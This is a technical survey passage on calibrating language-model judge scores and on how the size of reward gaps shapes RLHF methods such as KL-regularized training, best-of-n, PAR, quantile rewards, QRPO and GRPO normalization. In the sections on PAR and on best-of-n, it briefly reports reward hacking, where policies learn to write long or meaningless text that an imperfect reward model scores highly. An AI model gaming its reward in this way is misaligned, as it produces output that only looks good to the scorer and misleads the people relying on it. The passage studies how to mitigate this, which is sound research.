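*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) found that a language-model judge exaggerated gaps. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into source code, but the result is hard to read, so Asjad had a language model add clear names and comments. Claude Haiku 4.5 and one human rater scored 20 pairs of raw and refined code from 1 to 5.

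| Criterion | Human's gap | Judge's gap | Judge's gap divided by human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | 2.55 | 3.55 | 1.4 |
| Structure | 0.60 | 1.35 | 2.3 |
| Comments | 3.45 | 3.85 | 1.1 |
| Overall usefulness | 1.25 | 3.45 | 2.8 |

The rank correlation between the judge's and the human's overall ratings was 0.77, but the judge's gap was 2.8 times as large as the human's. Most of the difference came from the raw code, which the human rated 3.00 on average and the judge rated 1.30. The ratio of the judge's gap to the human's also varies too much between criteria for one rescaling to fix them all.

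We can't tell from the study which of the two was closer to the truth, because the rater had no experience in reverse engineering and gave exactly the same rating only 25% of the time when rescoring four of the pairs. But the example shows that a high rank correlation doesn't mean the size of a gap is accurate.

### Averaging the digit probabilities

Averaging the digits requires access to the judge's probabilities but no human labels. It removes the randomness of sampling and breaks most ties. Girrbach and colleagues compared it with using a single rating from 1 to 10 on ten benchmarks. Averaging raised mean accuracy from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 74% to 80% for Phi-4.

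Accuracy fell from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B, whose digit probabilities predicted quality poorly. The method failed completely for Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, because the model didn't follow the instruction to reply with only a rating.

Averaging also makes little difference if the judge reasons before it answers, because the reasoning usually determines the answer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a judge to reason and then label a response. The probability of the final label was below 0.1 or above 0.9 in 88% of cases.

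Girrbach and colleagues argue that averaged ratings solve the clustering problem because a developer can shift and stretch them freely. That works only if each step on the judge's scale represents the same difference in quality. Averaging relies on the same assumption, since it gives 4.0 whether the judge puts all its probability on 4 or splits it evenly between 3 and 5.

### Mapping judge ratings to human ratings

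With some human ratings, a developer can correct the scale directly. The simplest correction adds a constant. Sunkavalli fitted several corrections for each judge on 100 human-scored Portuguese essays and tested them on others:

| Correction | Typical error in points (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Constant | 160 |
| Straight line | 154 |
| Quantile matching | 178 |

Estimating a constant correction takes little data, and 10 essays were enough to reduce the error to 167. The correction helps most when scores are compared with a fixed threshold. For one severe judge and a pass mark of 600, it reduced the share of essays that failed despite a passing human score from 56% to 10%, but another 16% then passed when they should have failed.

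Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the gaps between scores or fix errors that depend on quality. The 12 judges were 88 points too severe on average. Adding 88 to every score would leave the weakest fifth of essays 150 points too high and the strongest fifth 128 points too low. These figures include the statistical artifact, so the true errors are probably smaller. The right constant also depends on the rubric, because asking for one overall score instead of five skill scores changed some judges' severity by most of a standard deviation of the human scores.

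Isotonic regression can correct unequal steps between a judge's ratings. It needs responses that both people and the judge have rated, and finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down. Suppose people give average ratings of 2.6, 3.1 and 4.4 to responses that the judge rated 3, 4 and 5. Isotonic regression replaces the judge's ratings with those averages, so the step from 3 to 4 becomes 0.5 and the step from 4 to 5 becomes 1.3. If the averages for two neighbouring ratings are in the wrong order, it gives both ratings the same value, which creates more ties.

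*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 expert-panel evaluations to fit a separate curve for each of three judges on each of four kinds of score. The judges had been too strict, so the curves raised their scores. But no score could go above 5, so the corrected scores covered a narrower range.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression can overfit when a judge's scores take only a few distinct values. Isotonic regression also can't reverse a wrong ranking by itself, so *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) first combines the judge's score with other information, such as response length, and then fits the isotonic curve to the result. This improved rankings by reducing length bias.

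Quantile matching gives each judge rating the human rating at the same percentile:

corrected rating = the human rating at the percentile of the judge's rating

Suppose a judge gives 10% of responses a 3, 30% a 4 and 60% a 5, while people give 10% of the same responses a 2, 30% a 3, 40% a 4 and 20% a 5. The bottom 10% get a 3 from the judge and a 2 from people, so quantile matching turns 3 into 2. It also turns 4 into 3 and leaves 5 unchanged. All of the judge's 5s stay tied, although people would give most of those responses a 4.

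*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 corrections to judges' ratings on five data sets with five-point scales. A version of quantile matching ranked first overall. It reduced the typical gap between the judge's rating and the human rating from about 0.77 to 0.53 points, but the judges' rank correlation with people stayed at 0.49.

Across methods, using ten times as much labeled data reduced the error by only about 4%. Stopping after 200 labeled examples gave results about 5% to 6% worse than the best point in each run. No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each prompt has its own rubric. Subasic and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each rubric or criterion.

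Quantile matching uses only the distributions of the judge's ratings and the human ratings, so it doesn't depend on whether the judge and people favour the same responses. If a judge's ratings were random, quantile matching would still spread them out like human ratings and create large but meaningless score gaps. Isotonic regression with enough data would instead give every response nearly the same score.

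This probably explains why quantile matching did so badly on the Portuguese essays. Sunkavalli attributes the error of 178 to overfitting. But the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180, and the judges' average correlation with them was 0.515. Any correction that gives a judge's scores the same average and spread as the human scores should have a typical error of about:

180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)) = 177

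Linear regression shrinks uncertain scores towards the average, and its expected error is 180 × √(1 − 0.515²), or 154. Both predictions are within a point of the results. Quantile matching is useful for reproducing the distribution of human ratings, but regression is better for using a score gap to predict how differently people would rate two responses.

### Rasch models

A many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, separates the quality of a response from the severity of the judge and the spacing of the scale:

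ln(P(rating k + 1) / P(rating k)) = quality − severity − threshold k

The model can also include a term for the difficulty of each criterion. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) defines a threshold as the point at which two neighbouring ratings are equally likely. Thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced. Suppose a judge with a severity of 0 has thresholds of −1 between 2 and 3, 0 between 3 and 4, and 3 between 4 and 5. A response at the bottom of the 3 range needs 1 more unit of quality to reach the bottom of the 4 range, and another 3 to reach the bottom of the 5 range. With a judge whose severity is 1, a response needs 1 more unit of quality to reach each threshold than it does with the first judge.

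Quality here is measured in log-odds, like a Bradley-Terry score. If a judge gives one of responses A and B a 4 and the other a 3, the judge's severity and the threshold cancel, and the log-odds that A got the 4 are A's quality minus B's. A gap of 1 therefore means a 73% chance that the better response got the 4. The 73% describes the judge's ratings, so it doesn't predict that 73% of people would prefer that response.

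If several judges rate the same responses, a Rasch model can estimate the judges' relative severity without human labels. Setting the zero point to a human standard requires human ratings of some of those responses, which Sunkavalli used. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted separate models to human and language-model raters, so the two scales have no shared zero point or unit unless something else links them. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* linked its scales by estimating thresholds from people's answers and keeping them fixed when scoring language models' answers.

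The same paper looked for at least 10 observations in each category, which is hard to reach with judges that rarely give a 1 or 2. Each response also needs more than one rating. If a single judge rates each response once on one criterion, all responses rated 4 get the same estimated quality and remain tied.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) also treats it as a requirement of the method that the ratings fit the model, since the estimates depend on it. In the essay study, the ratings fit poorly because a judge's scores for the five skills were more correlated than the model allows. Sunkavalli therefore used the model only to describe the ratings and checked its conclusions against the raw averages.

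*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) combines a Rasch model of ratings with a Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, so that both kinds of data estimate the same qualities. The paper applies this combined model to GPT-4's judgements of language models on MT-Bench, correcting for GPT-4's tendency to favour longer answers, answers shown second and models from its own developer. The corrected and uncorrected rankings ordered about 10% of pairs of models differently.

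### Turning comparisons into rewards

The judge can also compare responses instead of rating them, which can reveal differences that ratings miss, as in Landesberg's best-of-n test. Reinforcement learning still needs a number for each response, which ranking-based reward construction (RRC) gets by counting the response's wins.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a judge on 40,500 human comparisons with written reasons. For each prompt, the language model in training writes eight responses. In one version of RRC, the judge compares these responses with each other, and in the other, it compares each one with eight anchors, which are responses the reference policy wrote before training. Each win adds 0.1 to the reward, so a response that beats six anchors gets 0.6. The judge can also vote eight times on each comparison.

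The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with these rewards and with two alternatives: the score from an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences, and the judge's probability of preferring a response to a single reference response.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Judge's probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
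| Wins against other samples | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

The first two benchmarks report win rates against answers from an older GPT-4 model, WildBench gives a score out of 100, and MATH-500 measures the percentage of correct answers. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gains. In a test with a smaller judge and equal numbers of judge calls, averaging the judge's probabilities scored 30.1 on AlpacaEval 2, while the two versions of RRC without extra votes scored 36.4 and 35.8.

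Wang, Zhu and colleagues say that win counts work as rewards because the difference between two counts reflects the difference in quality. They prove that a reward leads to the right updates if it is a linear function of quality. They argue only intuitively that win counts are close to linear, since a much better response should beat more competitors.

Suppose a judge that makes no mistakes compares four responses with qualities of 90, 60, 59 and 10, and each win against another response adds 0.1 to the reward. The responses win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, so their rewards are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The responses with qualities of 60 and 59 differ in reward by as much as those with qualities of 59 and 10. RRC also resolves contradictory comparisons by putting all the responses in a single order, so its rewards are evenly spaced even when the judge makes mistakes, and they contain no information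 about the size of any difference in quality.

Anchors allow unequal reward gaps, but the gaps depend on the anchors' qualities. If the eight anchors have qualities from 50 to 57, responses with qualities of 49, 58 and 90 beat 0, 8 and 8 of them. The 9-point difference in quality between the first two responses produces a reward gap of 0.8, while the 32-point difference between the last two produces none. Such ties become more likely as training improves the language model and its responses start to beat every anchor.

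A judge makes fewer mistakes when the difference between two responses is large, so its mistakes can carry some information about the size of the difference. Voting removes much of this information, although it improved almost all of the results. If the judge prefers a slightly better response to an anchor 73% of the time and a much better one 98% of the time, eight votes raise those rates to about 96% and nearly 100%.

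RRC's gains are good evidence that comparisons can provide a better training signal than a judge's probabilities. But the gains probably come from more accurate rankings rather than from score gaps that match differences in quality. A developer could make the gaps meaningful by having people rate the anchors and choosing ones that are evenly spaced in quality.

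## How KL-regularized training and best-of-n selection use score gaps

Best-of-n selection picks the highest-scoring response, however large or small the score gap. In KL-regularized training, the effect of a gap grows exponentially with its size, so modest errors in the scores can change the trained model a lot.

### Exponential weighting

Consider a single prompt. Let ref(y) be the probability that the reference policy writes response y, π(y) the probability that the trained model writes it, and r(y) its score. KL-regularized training looks for the π that maximizes:

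average of r(y) − beta × average of ln(π(y) / ref(y))

Both averages are over responses from the trained model, and the second one is the KL divergence. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every response. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) differentiates the total with respect to π(y) to get this condition:

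r(y) − beta × (ln(π(y) / ref(y)) + 1) = the same constant for every response

Solving for π(y) gives the exponential weighting formula:

π(y) = ref(y) × e^(r(y) / beta) / Z

The normalizing constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It equals the average of e^(r(y) / beta) over responses from the reference policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that only the distribution given by this formula maximizes the KL-regularized objective, because any other model falls short of the maximum by beta times that model's KL divergence from this distribution. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes.

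Dividing the formula for response A by the formula for response B gives the odds between them:

π(A) / π(B) = ref(A) / ref(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / beta)

Training therefore multiplies the odds by a factor that depends only on the score gap and beta. Any prompt offset cancels, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta.

| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring response | Factor at beta = 1 | Factor at beta = 0.5 | Factor at beta = 0.1 |
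|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 | 7.4 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 | 55 | 485 million |

Suppose the scores are calibrated, the reference policy writes two responses equally often, and 62% of people prefer the first, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.5. With a beta of 1, the first response makes up 62% of the cases in which the trained model writes either one. With a beta of 0.1, the model writes it about 148 times as often as the second, even though 38% of people prefer the second. A small beta magnifies errors in the same way, so if the reward model overestimates a gap by 0.5, a beta of 0.1 makes the odds too high by a factor of 148.

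*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies what happens when beta gets very small and the reward depends only on whether an output is valid. Any advantage in average reward eventually outweighs closeness to the reference policy. The paper predicts that training will then concentrate on fewer and fewer valid outputs.

The formula describes where training would end if the network could represent any distribution and the optimizer ran long enough. Real training runs usually stop earlier, so two rewards with the same optimum can still produce different models.

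### Best-of-n uses only the order

Let F(y) be the quantile of response y, meaning the share of reference-policy responses to the prompt that score lower, and suppose there are no ties. If one of the n samples is y, best-of-n keeps it only if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability F(y)^(n − 1). Any of the n samples could be y, so the probability of ending up with y is:

n × F(y)^(n − 1) × ref(y)

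The scores affect this formula only through F, and any transformation that preserves their order leaves F unchanged. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) proves the same point using quantiles. The quantile of a random response is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so for any reward model, the highest of n quantiles has density n × u^(n − 1) at u. Its average is n / (n + 1), which is 0.8 for best-of-4 and 0.94 for best-of-16.

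*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that best-of-n is also a case of exponential weighting. Since F^(n − 1) equals e^((n − 1) × ln F), best-of-n gives the same distribution as KL-regularized training with ln F as the reward and a beta of 1 / (n − 1). Best-of-11, for example, corresponds to a beta of 0.1. The logarithm makes this reward much more sensitive to differences among bad responses than among good ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward by 0.69, as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th.

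KL-regularized training and best-of-n selection treat the same scores differently. Suppose the reference policy writes three responses equally often, and their scores are either 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 10. In either case, best-of-2 draws one of nine equally likely ordered pairs. Five contain the highest-scoring response, and only one contains the lowest-scoring response twice.

| Response | Best-of-2, either set of scores | Exponential weighting at beta = 1, scores 0, 1, 2 | Exponential weighting at beta = 1, scores 0, 1, 10 |
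|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1/9 (11.1%) | 9.0% | 0.005% |
| Middle | 3/9 (33.3%) | 24.5% | 0.012% |
| Highest | 5/9 (55.6%) | 66.5% | 99.98% |

Raising the top score from 2 to 10 changes nothing for best-of-2, but it makes the KL-trained model write the top response almost every time.

Best-of-n also can't make a response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Its KL divergence from that policy is at most ln(n) − (n − 1) / n, a bound that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses. The bound is 0.64 for best-of-4 and 1.84 for best-of-16. KL-regularized training has no such fixed limit, because a large enough score gap can outweigh any KL penalty.

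### The two methods often agree

With ordinary scores, the two methods differ less than in the example. If reference-policy scores follow a bell curve, best-of-16 raises the average score by 1.77 standard deviations, while KL-regularized training with the same KL divergence of 1.84 raises it by 1.92. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the two methods converge for long responses when n grows exponentially with length.

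Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) compared best-of-n and exponential weighting experimentally in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge, used it to label up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained much smaller reward models on these labels. They then applied both methods to the same 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts.

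For both methods, the true reward at the best amount of optimization grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, trained on labels without noise, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation with best-of-n and 99.1% with exponential weighting. Aouad and colleagues warn that optimizing further against an imperfect reward model can lower the true reward. Using only the order of the scores doesn't prevent this, because the top-ranked response may be the one with the largest error.

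KL-regularized training and best-of-n selection differ most when a few scores are far from the rest or when the spread of scores varies between prompts. Developers concerned about such gaps can transform the scores before KL-regularized training.

### Transformations give gaps new values

Applying an increasing function to the scores keeps the responses in the same order but changes the gaps between them, so it changes the result of KL-regularized training. Let c be a response's score minus the score of a reference response to the same prompt, and let σ be the logistic function, σ(c) = 1 / (1 + e^−c). The table shows how much a response's reward increases when c rises by 2 from different starting points. The last two rows assume that the reference policy's values of c are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.

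| Reward | From −4 to −2 | From −2 to 0 | From 0 to 2 | From 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log-sigmoid, ln σ(c) | 1.89 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Sigmoid, σ(c) | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Quantile, F | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Log quantile, ln F | 1.94 | 1.15 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

Changing beta can rescale a whole row, so only the proportions within each row matter when comparing them. The log-sigmoid and the log quantile give most of the reward for improving bad responses, while the sigmoid and the quantile give most of it for improving responses near the middle.

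### The log-sigmoid reward

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived the log-sigmoid from a different goal for training. They call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they want the trained model to write each response in proportion to:

ref(y) × P(y is good)^(1 / beta)

This matches exponential weighting if the reward is ln P(y is good). Under the Bradley-Terry model, P(y is good) is σ(c), where σ is the logistic function and c is the score gap between y and the reference response, so the reward is ln σ(c).

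In the paper's example, people would prefer one response to the reference response 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores differ by 2.3, so at a beta of 1, training multiplies the odds in favour of the second response by about 10. With the log-sigmoid transformation, the factor is 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference response is already good, people would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

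Subtracting the reference score is essential because a curved transformation doesn't cancel the prompt offset. If the offset is high, even bad responses end up on the flat part of the curve. The reference response also sets the score above which improvements add little to the transformed reward. For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores for each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that".

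Researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, at many strengths of the KL penalty. Training on a log-sigmoid transform of the score gave higher win rates over the reference policy than training on the raw score at every level of KL divergence, according to both a larger PaLM 2 model and a separate reward model. It also produced fewer very low and very high scores. Models trained on raw scores often formatted answers as lists or told users to consult a professional, and models trained with the log-sigmoid did so less often.

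The comparison was at equal KL divergence, so the gain doesn't come from the log-sigmoid keeping the model closer to the reference policy. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from the exponential weighting formula. Using the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference score made the results worse. The main weakness is that only language models and reward models judged the outputs, and the separate reward model was trained on the same preference data as the reward model used to train the policy.

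### A bounded reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and use σ(c) itself, averaged over one or more reference responses. They call this Preference as Reward (PAR), because σ(c) is the predicted share of people who prefer the response to the reference. The reward always lies between 0 and 1, which helps PPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable.

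The main experiment compared answers from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model before and after PPO training. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers, and the win rates are adjusted for answer length.

| Reward | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Model before PPO | 50% | 4.6 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Raw score, clipped | 0% | 1.3 |
| Raw score, standardized | 0.03% | 1.5 |
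| Raw score, rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.1 |

Training on raw scores ruined the model, which learned to write long or meaningless text that the reward model scored highly. Rescaling the raw scores to between 0 and 1 prevented most of the damage, even though it shrinks all the gaps by the same factor at any given point in training. This is equivalent to raising beta, so much of the improvement from 0.1% to 70.8% may come from a stronger effective KL penalty rather than from the shape of the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues also found that raising beta from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with raw scores.

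The shape seems to matter more in longer runs. When Fu and colleagues doubled the length of training, the win rate fell with the rescaled scores but stayed high with PAR. They also found that σ(c) matched the actual win rates up to about 0.8 (a score gap of 1.4), but less closely above that. In this setup, larger gaps were poor evidence of better responses, which is a good reason to give them little extra reward.

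PAR mainly prevents collapse. Fu and colleagues report that it improved the win rate of the best checkpoint only a little. On Qwen3-4B-Base, training on raw scores didn't collapse. With Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that uses no critic and normalizes rewards within each prompt, raw scores gave this model a slightly higher final win rate than PAR, 84% compared with 81%.

### Quantile rewards

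The sigmoid still depends on the size of the score gap, while the quantile reward F, like best-of-n, uses only the order of the scores. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates F by sampling responses from the reference policy and counting how many score lower than the response being trained on, with ties counting as half.

A response's quantile is the probability that the reward model scores it above a random response from the reference policy. The average quantile of the trained model's responses is therefore that model's win rate against the reference policy, so KL-regularized training on quantiles gives the best trade-off between this win rate and KL divergence. But a win rate counts a narrow win the same as a huge one, so this justifies using quantiles only if the developer doesn't care about the margin.

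Balashankar and colleagues call F a calibrated reward, using "calibrated" in a different sense from agreement with human choices. They report that a reward model was miscalibrated on most of ten prompts because its scores didn't rise in proportion to their ranks. Accurate scores will also be unevenly spaced if people find most answers about equally good and a few much worse, so this result isn't evidence that the score gaps are wrong.

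The paper also shows that the best transformation depends on how the developer will use the trained model. If users will see the best of four responses, an occasional excellent response is valuable, so the paper uses e^(10F) as the reward, where F is the response's percentile as a fraction. Moving from the 90th percentile to the 100th then raises the reward 55 times as much as moving from the 50th to the 60th. If an attacker will sample repeatedly and keep the most harmful response, the worst responses matter most. With the reward −e^(−10F), moving from the bottom to the 10th percentile raises the reward 148 times as much as moving from the 50th to the 60th.

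The experiments used PaLM 2, with 100 reference responses for each quantile estimate and a larger reward model to judge the results. Training on plain quantiles gave better win rates on helpfulness and harmlessness than three existing methods, including BOND, and similar win rates on summaries. Training on transformed quantiles gave best-of-4 win rates up to 3% higher than the best existing method on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. Win rates against the repeated-sampling attack were up to 5% higher.

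Estimated quantiles can't distinguish between responses that score higher than all the reference responses. With 100 reference responses, a response that scores slightly higher than all of them and one that scores far higher both get a reward of 1. These ties become more common as training improves the model, unless the developer updates the reference responses.

### An exact normalizing constant

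Quantile rewards also solve a computational problem. Taking the logarithm of the exponential weighting formula gives:

beta × ln(π(y) / ref(y)) = r(y) − beta × ln Z

If developers knew Z, they could train the model to match the right-hand side for one response at a time, using stored data and no reinforcement learning. But Z is hard to estimate because it is the average of e^(r / beta) over reference responses, and a few extremely high scores dominate that average. If the scores follow a standard bell curve and beta is 0.1, most of the average comes from responses about ten standard deviations above the mean. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that a reasonable estimate would need about 10^40 samples.

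Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, avoids the problem because Z cancels when two responses share a prompt. Matrenok and colleagues instead replace the score with its quantile. Quantiles of reference responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, whatever the prompt, so the average is a simple integral:

Z = beta × (e^(1 / beta) − 1)

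For a beta of 0.1, Z is about 2,203. The method, called QRPO, can then calculate exactly how much more or less likely each response should become. Matrenok and colleagues describe the result as approximately best-of-n with n = 1 / beta + 1, which is 11 here:

| Quantile of the response | Change in probability with QRPO | Change in probability with best-of-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | × 9.0 | × 9.9 |
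| 0.9 | × 3.7 | × 3.8 |
| 0.75 | × 0.82 | × 0.62 |
| 0.5 | × 0.07 | × 0.01 |
| 0.1 | × 0.001 | × 0.000000001 |

QRPO and best-of-11 treat good responses similarly, but best-of-11 penalizes bad ones far more because its reward is the logarithm of the quantile. In preliminary experiments, using the logarithm slightly reduced QRPO's performance.

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO (a variant of DPO) and REBEL, which trains on the size of the score gap between two responses. They trained 225 models with each method. The first four columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two starting models and two training sets. The last column shows the average share of tests that the Llama model's code passed on LeetCode problems.

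| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 32.7% |

DPO and REBEL learned from the same scores, but DPO used only which response scored higher. REBEL also used the size of the gap, but it did not clearly outperform DPO in any of the five columns. Apparently, either the gap sizes added little useful information here or REBEL didn't use it well. QRPO's advantage over REBEL is harder to interpret, because QRPO also learns from single responses rather than pairs.

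The quantile estimates were also very rough. For the Magpie-Air results, QRPO compared each training response with one reference response, so the estimate could only be 0 or 1. Using more reference responses helped when the training data came from the reference policy, but made little difference when the data came from a stronger model.

### When the size of a gap is worth keeping

The size of large gaps depends on things like how long the reward model was trained, so there is a reasonable case for using only the order of the scores. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GOPO* by changing only how GRPO turns scores into training signals. The language model writes eight responses to each prompt. GOPO gives the highest-scoring response a signal of 2, the lowest-scoring one −2 and the others evenly spaced values in between, however far apart their scores are.

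GPT-5 rated the GOPO-trained models above the GRPO-trained ones in most comparisons, usually by a small margin. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO's win rate was 52% to 61% on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. But its evenly spaced signals have a larger spread than GRPO's, and the paper's analysis shows that this makes the random part of each update about 1.3 times as large for groups of eight. GOPO also moved away from the reference policy faster, so some of the speed-up may come from larger updates, which a higher learning rate could also provide.

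Best-of-n selection ignores the size of score gaps, which does the most harm when one response is both rare and far better than the rest. Suppose the reference policy solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the correct solution scores 10 points higher than every wrong answer. Best-of-16 finds it only 1.6% of the time, while KL-regularized training at a beta of 1 would raise its probability to about 96%. But if the rare response is nonsense that gets the same high score by mistake, best-of-16 returns it 1.6% of the time and the KL-trained model writes it about 96% of the time. The right choice therefore depends on whether very high scores usually come from excellent responses or from scoring errors.

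Magnitudes also affect how much each prompt influences training. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no method using only ordinal feedback can always find the model people would most prefer. Suppose one model is better on a critical medical question and another is better on several minor ones. The order of the responses to each question doesn't show how much the medical question matters.

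Balashankar and colleagues prove that, with quantile rewards and no ties, the optimal model's KL divergence from the reference policy is the same for every prompt. Raw scores allow a larger divergence on prompts whose scores are more spread out.

Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 for a medical prompt and 0.5 for a poem prompt. The next table shows three ways to split a total KL divergence of 1.27 across the two prompts. For simplicity, the first row uses exponential weighting with equal divergence on each prompt instead of quantile rewards.

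| How training divides the divergence | KL on the medical prompt | KL on the poem | Total gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| By accurate scores | 1.20 | 0.07 | 3.3 |
| By scores that exaggerate the poem's gaps eightfold | 0.25 | 1.02 | 2.1 |

Accurate magnitudes raise the total gain by about 17%, and badly wrong ones lower it by about 24%. The reward model ranks every answer correctly in all three rows, so a developer couldn't use ranking accuracy to decide whether to keep the magnitudes.

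Even calibrated Bradley-Terry gaps can misrepresent how serious an error is, since an obvious typo can produce a larger gap than a dangerous drug dose. A developer who wants training to focus on serious errors needs scores that measure seriousness, and comparison data alone don't provide them.

With such scores, the log-sigmoid would be a reasonable compromise. It gives a response 10 points below the reference 7.9 less reward than one 2 points below it. That is almost the full 8-point difference, so a disastrous answer receives a much larger penalty than a mediocre one. The sigmoid would reduce the difference to 0.12, and quantile rewards would keep only the order. Above the reference, the log-sigmoid adds little reward for a higher score, which limits the damage when a score is too high but also gives up most of the benefit of a response that really is far better.

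## Normalizing and combining rewards during training

Training code usually shifts and rescales reward scores before using them to update the language model, and these steps determine how much a gap between scores affects the update.

### From a score to an update

In GRPO and similar algorithms, the language model writes a group of responses to each prompt. Training then changes the probability of each response in proportion to a number called its advantage. A positive advantage makes a response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Developers calculate advantages from scores with some or all of these steps:

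| Step | What it preserves | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group's mean (centring) | Every gap within a prompt | Differences between prompts' average scores |
| Limit scores to a fixed range (clipping) | Gaps inside the range | Gaps beyond the limits |
| Divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch | The ratio between any two gaps, even for different prompts | The overall unit |
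| Divide by the standard deviation of the group | The ratio between two gaps for the same prompt | Differences in spread between prompts |

Centring removes the prompt offset, which doesn't affect which response is better. RLOO, a simpler relative of GRPO, instead compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that centring and RLOO differ only by a constant factor. In a group of eight, centring gives advantages 7/8 as large as RLOO's.

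Clipping rewards is safer after centring them. Suppose two responses score 3 and 7, and the upper limit is 5. Clipping cuts the gap from 4 to 2. A Bradley-Terry model that scored the same responses 1 and 5 would predict the same preference probability, but clipping would leave its gap at 4.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of the last step with two groups of responses. One group has scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the other has scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both means are 0.5, but the standard deviations are 0.41 and 0.041.

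| Stage | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 |
| After centring | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | −0.05, 0, 0.05 |
| After centring and group division | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| After centring and batch division | −1.72, 0, 1.72 | −0.17, 0, 0.17 |

The gaps in the first group are ten times as large as those in the second. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation erases that difference, but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch keeps it. The last row assumes that the batch contains only these two groups.

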